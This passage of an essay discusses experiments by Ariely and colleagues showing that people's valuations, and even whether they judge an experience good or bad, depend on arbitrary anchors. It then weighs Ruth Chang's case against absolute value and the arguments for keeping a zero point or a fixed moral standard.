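People's difficulty in giving consistent values isn't peculiar to money. Ariely and colleagues had people choose between the noise and a drink of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would accept an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would accept 162 seconds. People may still have stable values and only be bad at converting them into dollars or into amounts of another unpleasant experience.

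Ariely and colleagues say that the pattern can create an "illusion of order" for anyone who sees only the later prices. The same illusion could make people overestimate how settled their own values are, but the experiments didn't test this, because nobody asked the participants whether they thought they had a scale. Each experiment had between 44 and 132 participants, nearly all of them students, so the effects could be larger or smaller in other groups.

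### When the sign is arbitrary too

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence and pretends to enjoy it so much that his friends pay him for a turn. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, tested whether people can be unsure whether an experience is good or bad. They told 146 students that their professor would be reading poetry, then asked half of them whether they would pay $2 to attend and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. All of them then learned that the reading was free. Of those asked about paying, 35% wanted to go, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

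The students might have taken the question as a hint about the quality of the reading. In a later experiment, 81 students therefore heard a minute of the poetry first, and the last digit of their social security number decided which question they answered. They could see both questions on the page. Of those asked about paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of the others. The question changed how many people put the reading on each side of zero, but it didn't turn a bad experience into a good one for everybody, since the average student in both groups still needed some payment to attend.

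Another 164 students priced poetry readings of different lengths. Those who had considered paying offered more for a longer reading, while those who had considered being paid demanded more. Each group treated length consistently, but the two groups disagreed about whether more poetry was better or worse.

People can overlook this uncertainty in easy cases. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) describes someone who would reject a subscription to *The Economist* at $1,000 and accept one at $10, in both cases without comparing it with anything. Both answers feel absolute, but to decide about a price in between, she has to find out what other magazines cost.

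### Why philosophers take value to be absolute

Ruth Chang's *Three Dogmas of Normativity* (2023) asks why philosophers assume that claims about value can be absolute. By "absolute" she means that a claim holds full stop, not only with respect to some consideration such as justice or beauty. "Human life is more valuable than cockroach life" can be absolute in this sense, although it is a comparison and involves no zero point. A ranking of paintings by beauty could hold on every menu of options without being absolute in her sense. Her target is closest to a single ranking that covers every kind of value together.

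Chang offers several explanations for the assumption. People want to keep track of value over time, as when someone on her deathbed concludes that her life has been good, without saying in what respect. It is also hard to name the respect in which a human life is worth more than a cockroach's, so people conclude that there isn't one. Chang thinks the deepest explanation is that philosophers model value on science. They imagine that reasons add up to a total, just as the gravitational forces of the earth, moon and stars on an object do. She suggests, similarly, that numbers work so well for lengths and weights that people expect them to work for love and justice, and so think that two comparable things must be equal unless one is better. She admits that this last explanation is speculative.

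Chang thinks the assumption is mistaken. "You are better than me" isn't a complete thought until we add "as a speller" or "as a moral agent", and it makes little sense to ask whether a doorstop's usefulness is better than the pleasure of a bowl of ice cream. Even cockroach life is better than human life with respect to surviving a nuclear holocaust. She concludes that "good, full stop" is a placeholder for the consideration that matters, which context or further thought has to supply.

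Chang's explanations are suggestions about other philosophers' thinking, and she doesn't test them. The wish to keep track of value may also be a good reason to want an overall ranking. Someone choosing between a career that serves justice and one that creates beauty has to compare them somehow. Chang can answer that a broader consideration, such as what makes a life flourish, covers both careers. But the person choosing may ask why they should care about flourishing rather than duty. Chang recognises that we need an account of which considerations matter in which situations, and it is hard to see how to give one without saying that some matter more in absolute terms.

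### Relative comparisons and "anything goes"

Some of the reluctance may come from confusing relative comparison with the view that no value judgement can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have often used the logic of preference to represent objective claims that one thing is better than another. For example, the claim that a broken arm is worse than a bruise is a comparison, and a person who denies it can be wrong. Chang's claims about value are also true or false once we know which consideration they concern.

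The worry is partly justified, because people who may choose their own comparison can make almost anything look good. A landlord whose flats are damp can say that they are better than sleeping on the street. His tenants can reply that the right comparison is with the same flats after repairs he could afford, but that reply depends on a rule about which comparisons count, and a relativist can't answer the landlord without one.

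### Reasons for keeping a zero or a fixed standard

A zero can help people notice that all their options are bad. In an example from the online essay *Utility is relative*, Kevin has lost his job and has to pay his rent today. A jeweller offers him exactly the rent for a watch worth twice as much. *Utility is relative* argues that he should accept if all his other options are worse, because the aim is to find the best option, whether or not its value is positive. A defender of the zero can reply that Kevin's sense of getting a terrible deal is useful, because it makes him look for a better one. His ranking puts the jeweller's offer first but doesn't show how bad the offer is.

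A relativist can answer by adding "keep searching" as an option. Suppose the jeweller offers $1,000 and will wait until the evening. Asking elsewhere costs Kevin $50 worth of time and effort, and gives him a 50% chance of selling the watch for $1,600. On average, searching leaves him 0.5 × $600 − $50 = $250 better off than selling now. This calculation uses the distances between outcomes but no zero point. It also works in cases where a zero point would be misleading, because someone with a good offer may still gain by looking for a better one, and the prisoner in hell may gain nothing by looking.

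The answer falls short when people don't know what they might find. Kevin has to think of searching and estimate his chances, which is hard for someone who is about to lose his home. A feeling that things are bad can prompt him to look without any estimate. But a comparison with how his life usually goes could cause that feeling, so it needn't mark a true boundary between good and bad. Adding "do nothing" to the options is less helpful, because for Kevin that may mean eviction, which isn't neutral.

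Fixed standards also allow people to criticise a whole society. *Choosing the Zero Point* recommends that people judge their own virtue by comparing themselves with a typical person in their position. By that measure, a slave owner who is slightly kinder than his neighbours is above zero, even though he and his neighbours are all below zero by a fixed standard.

The relativist can instead compare owning people with freeing them, which the slave owner could do. This comparison gives the right verdict without a zero and shows what he should do instead. But the criticism works only if freeing people is better than owning them in his society as well as in ours. Accepting this commits the relativist to a fixed order for those two options, though not to a unit, a zero or a ranking of everything else. Without accepting it, the relativist can report that we disapprove of slavery but can't tell the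 slave owner that he is wrong.

Standards that move with the world can hide a slow decline. If a town resets its zero every year, a river that keeps getting slightly dirtier will always score 0. The town could still notice the decline without a fixed zero by comparing the river with photographs from ten years ago. *Choosing the Zero Point* deals with a related problem. If bad things keep happening, the world will soon fall far below a zero placed at its present state. The paper therefore compares the world with how it would develop if a random person from the same group took the writer's place.

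The hardest reason for a relativist to answer is that some things seem bad in themselves. A relativist can say that severe pain is bad because it is better not to have it, much as Brogan defined "bad". This correctly counts the pain as bad, but someone with her hand on a hot stove doesn't seem to be comparing being in pain with not being in pain. In the experiment with electric shocks, the other shocks changed how much people would pay to avoid a medium one, but that is no reason to think a context could make them want that shock for its own sake.

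Ariely and colleagues chose a poetry reading because it was ambiguous, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad. A person could therefore have a firm zero point for pain but none for poetry. This would restore only part of an absolute scale, because a person may know whether each part of an experience was good or bad and still be unable to say whether the whole was good. Ariely and colleagues give the example of a holiday with quiet hours on the beach and delicious meals, but also screaming children, money worries and stressful journeys.
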